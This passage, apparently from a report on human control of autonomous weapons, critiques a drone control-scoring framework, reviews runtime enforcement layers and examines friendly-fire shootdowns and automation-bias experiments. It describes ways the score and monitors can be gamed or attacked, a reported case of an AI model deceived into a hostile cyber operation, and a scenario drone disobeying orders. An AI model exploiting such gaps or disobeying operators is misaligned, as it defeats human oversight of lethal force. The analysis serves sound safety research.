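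The choice of target also affects when the dashboard alerts the commander. An alert comes when the correction measure falls below 0.6, so a value of 0.67 triggers none, although a caption in the paper wrongly puts it below the threshold. With a target of 0.6, the alert would come only when a drone carried out less than 36% of a correction. If failure to carry out corrections fully had been the only problem, the formation would have stayed at Elevated, with all its permissions and no compulsory review.

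The formation became Restricted only because the agreement measure fell to 0.58. The minimum of 0.67 and 0.58 would still have been 0.58 if the drone had obeyed completely, so it did not capture the combined effect of disagreement and disobedience, contrary to what Sahoo writes. The coherence measure did not reflect the disobedience either: it stayed at 1, when it should have fallen to 7/8, or about 0.88, because one of the eight drones was acting against its orders.

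The recovery at minute 45 is also not fully explained. The overall score cannot be higher than any of its parts, and the budget measure was 0.71 at minute 33. Because irreversibility only accumulates, the overall score could reach 0.86 only if a commander raised the drone's budget from 5 points to about 10.4 or reset the count of 1.45 points already used. The framework allows this, but the story does not include it. Either decision would return the formation to Normal without improving anyone's contact with the drones or understanding of them.

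These slips are easy to correct, but a budget of 5 would be a more serious problem on an armed drone. If everything else is in order, the first fully irreversible action lowers the score to 0.8 and the second to 0.6, which both count as Elevated. Only the third, which lowers it to 0.4, triggers restrictions. The drone could therefore transmit three weapon releases before the score alone stopped it. If the score is set by the drone with the least budget left, eight drones taking turns could transmit two releases each and then one more, for a total of 17, and the collective budget of 25 would not prevent any of them.

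Any budget above zero, however small, lets the first irreversible action go ahead, because the rule as written makes the agent pause only once its total has reached the budget. Agents must show the commander their planned actions and how much of the budget they expect to use, and an attentive commander could intervene. But to prevent the first strike reliably, the system would have to check the total before each action or require approval for every release.

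### What a high score can hide

The agreement measure compares the agent's confidence with the operator's, and both can be wrong. Suppose the commander at the river had glanced at the drones' assessment at minute 23 and entered the same confidence. The gap would have been zero and the agreement measure 1. With the other figures unchanged, the overall score would have been 0.85 instead of 0.64, and the drones would have stayed at Normal. The enemy's deception would have worked completely, and the dashboard would have shown better control than it did when the commander was suspicious. People often accept automated advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias.

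Contact has a similar weakness. A checkpoint succeeds when the operator confirms the agent's summary, so an operator who presses "confirm" without reading resets the clock just as one who spends two minutes finding an error does. Procurement officials are supposed to verify that the summaries are comprehensible, but the score does not depend on whether anyone has understood them.

The formula for the correction measure is flawed because it divides one distance by another and ignores direction. If a commander tells a drone to move two kilometres north, away from a village, and it moves two kilometres south, over the village, it still scores 1, the maximum. A drone that moves farther than ordered also scores 1, because the measure is capped at 1. Engineers could fix this by comparing where the drone ended up with where it should have gone.

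Averaging can hide a dangerous misunderstanding. An agent that interprets 99 test orders perfectly and one completely wrong scores 0.99 for interpretation, even if that one was the order to stop firing. The measure also depends on a panel having written down the intended meanings in advance, so it is unclear how it could change during a mission, as it does in the river story.

The score also does not include anything about the target. A perfectly obedient agent in close contact with a commander who orders an unlawful attack can score close to 1. That may be acceptable for a measure of control, because the commander is plainly responsible, but a high score does not mean that an attack respects distinction or proportionality. Sahoo lists integration with humanitarian law among the unfinished parts of the framework.

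The framework is strict, however, with weapons that lose contact. A missed checkpoint immediately limits an agent to reversible actions. Under these rules, with a checkpoint every 15 minutes, the radar munition would lose permission to strike 15 minutes into its two-hour search. If the maximum time without contact were an hour, the score would put it into its safe state after 48 minutes. Wood would probably find this too strict, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably find it too lenient.

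Falling scores also give the operator more work just as control is weakening. At the Restricted level, the operator must complete a checkpoint before every new sequence of actions, and at the Minimal level someone must authorise each action separately, possibly for eight drones at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, argues that a takeover button offers little protection if the operator lacks information, training or time. When a machine hands over control, it should report its current state, the hazard, the available actions and the time left to respond. Engineers should also test how quickly and how well people take over under a realistic workload. Sahoo accepts that the combined demands on operators need testing, and suggests that AI could handle some routine monitoring. That would add another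 machine whose output the operator might accept too readily.

### Enemies who attack the score

An enemy may be able to disable the drones by making the score fall, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". It could inject strange data until a measure drops, or fake evidence that a good sensor has been compromised, so that the commander resets true beliefs. It could also make healthy drones look abnormal, so that the system isolates them and breaks up the formation.

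The river story comes close to such an attack. False data about one target caused eight drones to lose permission to do anything irreversible for about five minutes. If they had been armed and guarding the crossing, an enemy could have used those minutes to cross. Because the score is the lowest of the six measures, an attacker needs to corrupt only one of them.

The proposed defences include keeping the thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved ranges, and practising against this kind of attack before deployment. Practice is clearly useful. Random thresholds make the system harder to exploit, but they also make it harder for commanders to predict when the drones will stop working, which may lead them to look for ways to switch the system off. An attacker using simple jamming would not need to exploit the exact thresholds, because every missed checkpoint limits the drones.

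A weapon that stops when people lose control of it gives the enemy a reason to disrupt that control. The alternative is a weapon that keeps attacking without it. Stopping is usually the safer response during a strike near civilians, but it could be fatal for a ship under missile attack, so the same thresholds are unlikely to suit both. Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration with real data.

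### Minimum or weighted sum

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, take a different approach to scoring. They assess software that chooses its own targets and actions once a state has released it. Their score rates a whole weapon or operation and does not change its permissions during use. It is a weighted sum of five ratings: how well the state understands the weapon (*U*), can predict its actions (*P*), can override it (*O*), has time to intervene (*T*), and can audit it afterwards (*A*):

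$$0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

In a weighted sum, high scores on some measures can offset low scores on others. A weapon that nobody can stop, but that is perfect in every other respect, scores 0.70, or 0.80 if the five weights are equal. Using the lowest of the five scores instead of their weighted sum would give the weapon a 0.

The pass mark rises with the probability that the target is civilian. With the settings that Nayak and colleagues chose, it is 0.7 times that probability, plus 0.28. At a probability of 85%, the pass mark is 0.875 and the unstoppable weapon fails. At 50%, the pass mark is 0.63 and the weapon's total is high enough to pass.

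Nayak and colleagues know about this problem and give their own counterexample. A weapon with a rating of 0.60 for override and perfect ratings otherwise scores 0.88, just above the pass mark of 0.875, although their standard calls for an override rating of about 0.93. They therefore require every rating to pass separately as well. One bad rating is then enough to fail the weapon, which is the main advantage of a minimum. The difference is clear from a few cases, with the minimum calculated from their ratings:

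| Weapon | Weighted sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No override, otherwise perfect | 0.70 | 0 |
| Override 0.60, otherwise perfect | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Stuxnet, the worm that targeted Iran's uranium centrifuges | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Invented, well-governed defensive system | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The last case also shows how much the result depends on the rater. Three runs of a language model using the same criteria agreed closely, but they gave the invented system only 0.80 to 0.82, which turned its pass into a fail at the 0.875 mark. All eleven real operations failed under both sets of ratings. Such scores may be good for detecting very weak control, but a narrow pass means little. The same caution applies when a drone is allowed to act at a score of 0.61 but not at 0.59.

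The minimum is better than a plain average for deciding whether to grant permission to use force. A plain average of the river drones' six measures at minute 28 would have been 0.78, and the drones would have kept every permission while one of them was disobeying an order. But the minimum treats all the measures as if they were on the same scale. A drone that has half its budget left and a drone that carries out half of a correction both get 0.5, though the second is much more alarming. It might be safer to replace the single number with a separate rule for each measure. For example, any clearly disobeyed order could end permission to attack until a person has looked into it. Commanders would also find it easier to understand why a drone had stopped.

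### Enforcing limits from outside the agent

Sahoo requires a separate governance layer to impose the restrictions triggered by a low score, so that the agent cannot reason its way around them. Sahoo is most specific about scores below 0.4, where the layer takes tools away from the agent, and explains less about how the layer would enforce the "reversible actions only" rule between 0.4 and 0.6.

Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, argues that an AI agent should not be responsible for enforcing its own limits. In a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, attackers deceived an AI model into treating a hostile operation as an authorised defensive exercise. Safeguards inside a model depend on the model's own reading of the situation, so an enemy who can deceive the model can often get past them too. Oktenli wants a separate mechanism, ideally anchored in hardware,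 to check authority at the moment of action. Before a high-stakes act, the weapon would wait for a limited time and abort if no authorisation arrived.

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built a prototype of such a mechanism for business software. Like the legal interlock in Blycha and colleagues' scheme, it checks each action against a set of rules before the agent can act. It blocks any action that the rules do not expressly permit, even if an attacker has tricked the agent into attempting it. It also blocks the action if the checking software has an error. The checks took less than 10 milliseconds, fast enough for most weapons. The prototype does not stop an attacker from corrupting the agent's reasoning, and a corrupted agent can still do harm with the actions it is allowed.

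The prototype also addresses a slower failure. Organisations often start with a cautious trial and then relax one limit after another, until the agent has far more authority than anyone decided to give it. Joshi and colleagues make the limit part of the recorded rules. If a unit lowered its drones' threshold for restrictions from 0.6 to 0.4 because the drones kept stopping at bad moments, it would have to change the rules formally and leave a record.

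Old approvals are another danger. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that attackers can exploit an outdated "allow" decision if a system checks permissions only at startup. It recommends checking them at each use. It also advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on any ordinary reading excludes weapons, though it notes that defence organisations increasingly use agents.

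Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, tie each approval to the facts it was based on. In their example, an AI agent may approve insurance claims below 5,000 dollars without a senior colleague. It approves one for 4,800 dollars, and then a revised estimate raises the loss to 7,200. The controller cancels the permission to pay and sends the case to a senior reviewer. The old approval would remain invalid even if the estimate returned to 4,800.

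In a weapon, this could catch some changes that an advance order misses. For example, a commander approves a strike on a radar truck with nobody nearby, and then an ambulance pulls up. A sensor reports it, and the approval lapses before the missile is launched. If the ambulance drives away, the commander has to decide again. Sahoo's framework is less strict, because the drones regain permissions when their score recovers. A safer combination would automatically remove permission to attack when the score falls but require a person to restore it.

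Bhadane and colleagues tested their controller on 42 scripted cases. It identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated, held back 14 of the actions, and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it was bound to miss all 15. A missile strike, unlike a payment, cannot be compensated for after the fact. The controller's guarantee also assumes that the recorded facts are true. If a sensor reports an ambulance as a radar truck, the checks will still pass and the approval will stand.

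The article for the Modern War Institute points out that checking actions one at a time can also miss the danger of combined actions. Moving, scanning and opening a file may each be harmless but together prepare an attack. The irreversibility budget partly addresses this by adding up the scores of individual actions. But reconnaissance and database queries score close to 0, so a long and dangerous sequence of preparations may use almost none of the budget before the final step.

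The most extensive test figures come from Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, who simulated a robot arm on a mobile base. Their external layer checked actions beforehand and also monitored them as they happened. Over 1,000 trials, it produced these results:

- it blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started, compared with 59.5% for simple fixed rules;
- it detected 61.3% of violations that arose during an action, while methods that only check beforehand detected none;
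- the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% for the methods that only check beforehand.

The gap between checking beforehand and monitoring throughout is plausible, since a check before launch cannot catch something that happens later. But the detection figure is little evidence of how well real sensors would perform. The simulation decided at random whether the monitor noticed a violation, using probabilities that Qin and colleagues had set. These averaged 60%, so the result was bound to be close to that. They also found that the monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it was designed to ignore people in three of the four settings. A weapon with its monitor configured for an empty desert could also fail to detect people if somebody took it to a town without changing the setting.

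The external layer can also fail, either because its rules are badly written or because it crashes. If it crashes, the system must either continue unmonitored or stop. Qin and colleagues chose to have the system stop, but accepted that stopping could itself cause failures when time is short.

In a separate test, their layer blocked every high-risk action that lacked human approval, and without the layer every such action went ahead. The simulation generated the approvals at random, so the layer achieved this result without anyone understanding the situation or exercising judgement.

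## How well people supervise weapons and targeting software

Requiring an operator's approval protects people only if the operator can tell a good target from a bad one in the time available. Air-defence crews have done this job for decades with systems that classify targets and can fire on their own, and investigators have studied several of the crews' mistakes in detail. Researchers have also run experiments in which people get advice from a machine about what to attack, although few participants had military training.

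### One minute to judge a radar track

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its software tracks objects on radar and classifies them by their flight path and other features. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each interceptor launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

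On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was descending towards its base, killing both people on board. The crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system sent a coded Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

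The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors, five of which concern the Patriot battery. These were some of the main problems:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that its crew did not know about.
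- The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit and could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew broke no rule by firing. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence, and that nobody had been charged or disciplined. The American account also emphasized the aircraft's failed IFF more than the battery's role.

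Formally, this was a supervised weapon. A trained crew looked at the target and had a minute to decide, with the authority to refuse. But they had no information that contradicted the screen, and the one check they could make, the IFF query, seemed to confirm the software's mistake.

### A safeguard that turned into a launch order

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the Patriot's software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched them back to "ready", according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s.

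On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 died. Hawley thinks the interceptor, which searches for its target with its own seeker in the last part of its flight, found the aircraft when there was no missile to hit.

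The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Having several people review a target adds little protection if they all rely on the same faulty track.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He had written a paper in 1992 warning about the use of automatic mode, and a senior member of the investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

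The commander of the Army's air-defence centre, Major General Michael Vane, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen on which nothing unusual happens for days. They also lose track of the situation when software does most of the work, and need time to catch up when something goes wrong. In the Patriot cases, the operators had about a minute.

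### How much trust was reasonable

The crews had some reason to trust the system. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight engagements successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the software misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would make fewer than one alarm in 200 false. Operators should therefore have been much more suspicious of alarms in Iraq than in a war with heavy missile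 attacks. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Army had designed the procedures and training for heavy attacks, and recommended giving operators more control.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that the problem goes well beyond the Patriot. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. In their view, decades of automation have moved operators from controlling these weapons to monitoring them, leaving them with a "minimal" yet "impossibly complex" job. Armed forces have come to accept this as normal without openly deciding to. Bode and Watts say that to have meaningful control of a specific attack, operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation, and have the capacity to question the machine's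 decision.

The crew in the Tornado case had little of any of these. Bode and Watts cite an account that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. They also note that since 1987 US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before missile defences fire, but has never defined the phrase. Hawley says officials treated a similar requirement as met even if it meant "not much more than having a warm body at the system's control station".

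Bode and Watts chose cases that ended in disaster, so their study cannot show how often operators catch mistakes. There is rarely an inquiry when an operator correctly refuses to fire at an airliner. The cases are better evidence of how supervision fails. Lack of time, poor information and misplaced trust appear in them repeatedly.

More manual control would not have prevented every mistaken shootdown. In January 2020, an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 after repeated warnings that cruise missiles were coming. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and could not reach superiors to ask for permission. Bode and Watts think the crew was probably operating the system manually, because the software would not have mistaken an airliner for a cruise missile, which flies very differently.

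Crews can also trust a machine too little. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the Aegis combat system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own mistaken judgement and shot the plane down.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) covers the *Vincennes*, the Patriot shootdowns and two later failures of military software. Ding accepts that operators made mistakes, but argues that much of the responsibility lies with senior procurement officials and contractors, whose choices about the software set them up to fail. In the Patriot's case, the developers were too disconnected from the soldiers who would use it. This explanation fits the evidence better than blaming a lieutenant. It also implies a limit to what a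 supervisor can contribute, since the crew that shot down the Tornado could not have narrowed the Patriot's classification criteria by being more alert.

### The same mistake in the Red Sea

These failures also occur with newer equipment and more experienced officers. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement, which had been attacking the ships that night. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18.

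TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which summarises the Navy's investigation, describes a long chain of failures. The sailors on watch did not know that the cruiser's IFF system was not working properly. The data link that should have shown the positions of friendly aircraft had also been failing. The crew missed or ignored calls to cease fire. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

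The commanding officer decided to fire, so a senior person did approve this attack. The investigation called that decision "neither responsible nor prudent". It also found that the officer had little awareness of the situation and that the crew could not help restore that awareness. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake strongly enough.

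A commander in this position needs to know which sensors have failed as well as what the working ones show. A missing IFF reply is evidence of an enemy only if the equipment can receive replies. In both the Tornado and *Gettysburg* cases, people treated the lack of a signal from a broken system as information about the target.

### Experiments with advice about targets

Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can measure how often people accept a wrong answer, because the researchers know the right one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest such experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, then received advice and could change their answer.

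The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject an algorithm's advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much. This automation bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make some operators worse supervisors, by giving them confidence in the machine before they learn where it fails.

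Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant went through these steps:

1. They learned to tell the two sides' aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail, and practised five times.
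2. They saw ten partly hidden aircraft, with a limit of seven or ten seconds, and classified each one.
3. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still in testing.
4. Participants kept or changed their answer.

Kahn and colleagues report that in the five easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages understate how often people followed bad advice, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. A statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice put the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets' rate was still about half the public's, and the difference is unlikely to be due to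 chance.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. This figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant. They describe these trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant, and they count 1,592 of them. But 702 people in five easier rounds, with AI advice in four of nine conditions, would produce only about 1,560 trials in total. Participants who were right from the start and stayed right may therefore have been counted as rejecting good advice. For the same reason, the share of people who gave up a correct answer because of the AI's advice was probably higher than the reported 8.3% or 18.2%.

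It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but knowledge of AI did not predict resistance to bad advice in their model. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, so they had less reason to rely on advice. In the practice rounds, they were right 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than chance. The difference in resisting bad advice remains after adjusting for practice scores, but the model cannot separate the effect of training from the kind of person who gets into West Point. The surveys were also three years apart.

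In another result relevant to weapons approval, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the testing was good, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" source was wrong as often as the other one. The label therefore made the cadets more willing to follow bad advice as well as good.

People did far worse in a task where they could not check the machine's answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people eight images in a row, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One of the images then reappeared without its mark. Participants said from memory whether it had been marked as enemies or allies, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, answered again, and decided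 whether to fire a missile from a drone. The robot said it could make mistakes, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and in 61.9% their decision about whether to kill was the opposite of what their first answer implied. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

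The participants used some judgment about when to give in, since they were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones and more likely to change answers they felt unsure about. If they had changed 58.3% of their answers regardless of whether the answers were right, accuracy would have dropped to about 46%. But a measure of control that rewards agreement, such as the one in the Control Quality Score, would have given this team a higher score after the robot's advice than before it.

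Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not try to model how armed forces identify targets. They wanted a task that felt serious and left people uncertain. Neither experiment comes very close to the Patriot crew's situation:

| | Aircraft task | Robot task | Tornado shootdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft | Brief images, then no limit | About one minute |
| Could people check the machine's answer? | Yes, in the easier rounds | No, only from memory | Barely, without a wider air picture |
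| How often was the machine wrong? | About half the time | About half the time | Rarely |
| Cost of wrongly holding fire | None | None | Possibly the crew's own lives |

The last two rows suggest that real crews may find it harder to refuse than the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People may therefore supervise a more reliable weapon less well. Fear of the consequences might also make it harder for a crew under attack to refuse, or make an operator far from danger more careful.

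Neither experiment tests how well people monitor an automatic weapon and intervene, because participants had to respond to a recommendation. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which nobody acts because the machine has raised no alarm. Their results are therefore more relevant to operators who approve each attack than to those who can only intervene. Cadets with a few minutes of practice are also only a rough substitute for sergeants who have been at war for many nights. Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and want to repeat it with non-commissioned and more experienced officers.

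### Targeting aids in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Armed forces also use software that recommends targets but does not attack them. These aids are not autonomous weapons, because a person decides whether to attack and uses a separate weapon to do so. That person's task is close to that of an operator who approves a weapon's proposed target, so records of how armed forces use the aids would be valuable evidence of how well people supervise such weapons. Most public information about their use comes from journalists, unnamed officers and the armed forces themselves.

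The best-known dispute is about Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected militants. In April 2024, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person the software flagged, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the early claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

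Outsiders cannot tell which of the two explanations is right without records of how long reviewers took and how many recommendations they refused. Better training might help if reviewers trusted Lavender too readily, but if commanders had decided that a certain error rate was acceptable, a perfectly alert reviewer who followed orders would have approved many of the same strikes. Kahn and colleagues similarly blame the organisation, not automation bias, when its procedures require soldiers to trust software more than its accuracy justifies.

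Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Kahn and colleagues list these systems as decision aids but report no review times, so their work is evidence that such software is in use, but not of how well people supervise it.

The US Maven Smart System combines sensor data and uses image recognition to help find targets. Before 2026, 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Kahn and colleagues take these details of the Iran war from Bloomberg's reporting and give no figure for how long anyone examined each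 target.

Faster targeting software can still leave time for careful review. If Maven cuts the search for a target from five hours to five minutes, an analyst could spend another half hour checking the result and still finish far sooner than before. But if a staff one-hundredth the size handles the same number of targets, each person has a hundred times as many. The commander chooses whether to use the saved time for checking or for more strikes. That choice is available for a building on a target list, which will usually still be there in an hour, but Patriot crews did not have it when an object seemed about to hit their battery.

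### What helps people catch errors

More time helps when new information arrives during it. The Tornado's changing flight path, for example, would probably have corrected the software within moments. More time would have helped much less in the robot task, where participants could think for as long as they liked but had nothing more to look at. An architecture that adds a compulsory pause before each attack should therefore specify what the operator can learn while waiting.

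Separate sources of information seem at least as important. The British inquiry thought the Patriot crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado if they had seen the wider air picture. The experiments also suggest that separate information helps. Cadets who could check an aircraft's wings and tail seldom followed wrong advice, while people who had only their memory followed it more often than not. The participants and tasks differed too much for an exact comparison, but the chance to check probably explains some of the difference. For a weapon that proposes targets, this would mean showing the operator the original image or data from another sensor, as well as the software's label and confidence.

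Some designers reasonably want operators to record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that they have something to compare with the advice. Participants in both experiments did this, but in the robot task most of them still deferred to the machine. Neither study included a group that saw the advice first, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

The most relevant broader evidence is Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of research on automation bias. As Kahn and colleagues summarise it, the most effective designs get people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. This is evidence against the common assumption that operators will judge a weapon's output better if a screen explains how the weapon produced it.

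After 2003, according to Hawley, the Army accepted that the Patriot is not always right, added oversight of decisions to fire, and began to train crews on incidents like those in Iraq. Trainees now learn how to question the system's classification of a track. These changes are sensible, but Hawley gives no figures showing that crews catch more errors as a result. The training did not become much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In later tests of Patriot software, crews kept making similar mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

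Hawley recommends long, practical training with difficult cases, so that operators learn when to trust the system. Lyell and Coiera's finding that people stayed more alert when the automation sometimes failed offers some support for this. Instructors can safely create such failures in a simulator by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, for trainees to catch. It is less clear how long the alertness would last once trainees returned to a real system that was almost always right.

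TWZ reported that the Navy responded to the *Gettysburg* shootdown with 15 training initiatives and more than $55 million to correct faults in the Aegis system. The software work may matter more than the training because it addresses the IFF problem, which officials found was not limited to one cruiser. A working IFF system prevents some errors that people would otherwise have to catch.

Organisations also have some choice about how much they rely on automation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to show how differently organisations can use similar technology. It recommends consistent design that takes human limits into account and clear communication of any changes to existing users. The "ready" order in 2003 shows the need for consistency, because it could mean "prepare" or "fire" depending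 on a setting that the person giving it could not be relied on to remember. A separate, unmistakable command to fire would have been a better safeguard than asking everyone to be more vigilant.

The strictest remedy took the launch decision away from Patriot crews. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required them to get its specific permission before every launch, even in self-defence. The Patriots did not fire again in that campaign, at friendly aircraft or anything else. Hawley says getting permission would often have taken too long to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq launched no more missiles that the Patriots needed to intercept.

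## The objection that these designs are only procedural

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its procedures but had almost no basis for refusing to fire. Critics who raise the procedural objection expect similar failures from much more elaborate governance architectures. They predict that everyone will complete the required steps and the records will be in order, but nobody will really have controlled the use of force.

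### The argument in steps

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A weapon is under meaningful human control only if people's understanding and decisions make a real difference to what it attacks.
2. A governance architecture produces evidence that people completed certain steps, such as signing an approval, setting a limit or confirming a summary.
3. People can complete all these steps without making a real difference to what the weapon attacks.
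4. Therefore, this evidence does not show that the weapon is under meaningful human control.

The conclusion is only that the paperwork cannot establish control, not that control is absent, which is a narrower claim than some critics suggest. The conclusion also does not rule out a better architecture, because premise 2 describes only the usual designs. A system that tested whether operators refuse bad recommendations would produce a different kind of evidence.

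How convincing premise 3 is depends on the view of control behind premise 1. For Wood, a commander who carefully chooses the search area and the type of target has already exercised the control that matters, so a signed order recording those choices would be fairly good evidence of control. Someone who thinks control requires a judgement about each attack would say that the same order is very little evidence of it.

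Critics have four main reasons for thinking that people can follow a procedure without having control: completing the steps can replace actual control, buyers can assess their own weapons, responsibility can be split among too many people, and limits can loosen over time. Some opponents also think premise 1 asks for too little, because they believe a machine should not select a person to kill, however much difference people made beforehand.

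### When a completed step stands in for control

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that American policymakers treat human review as the default safeguard for AI in civilian government and assume that it will keep accountability intact. Green (2022) studied policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that these policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. The mistake is to treat a completed procedural step as proof of the control it was meant to secure.

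An article in The Cove, an Australian Army professional journal, describes how this could happen in a targeting cell. A commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI system, with a stated confidence of 0.94, and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. No standard procedure covers the situation, so the commander invents one, asks some questions over the radio and authorises the attack. The strike goes well, which the article attributes partly to luck.

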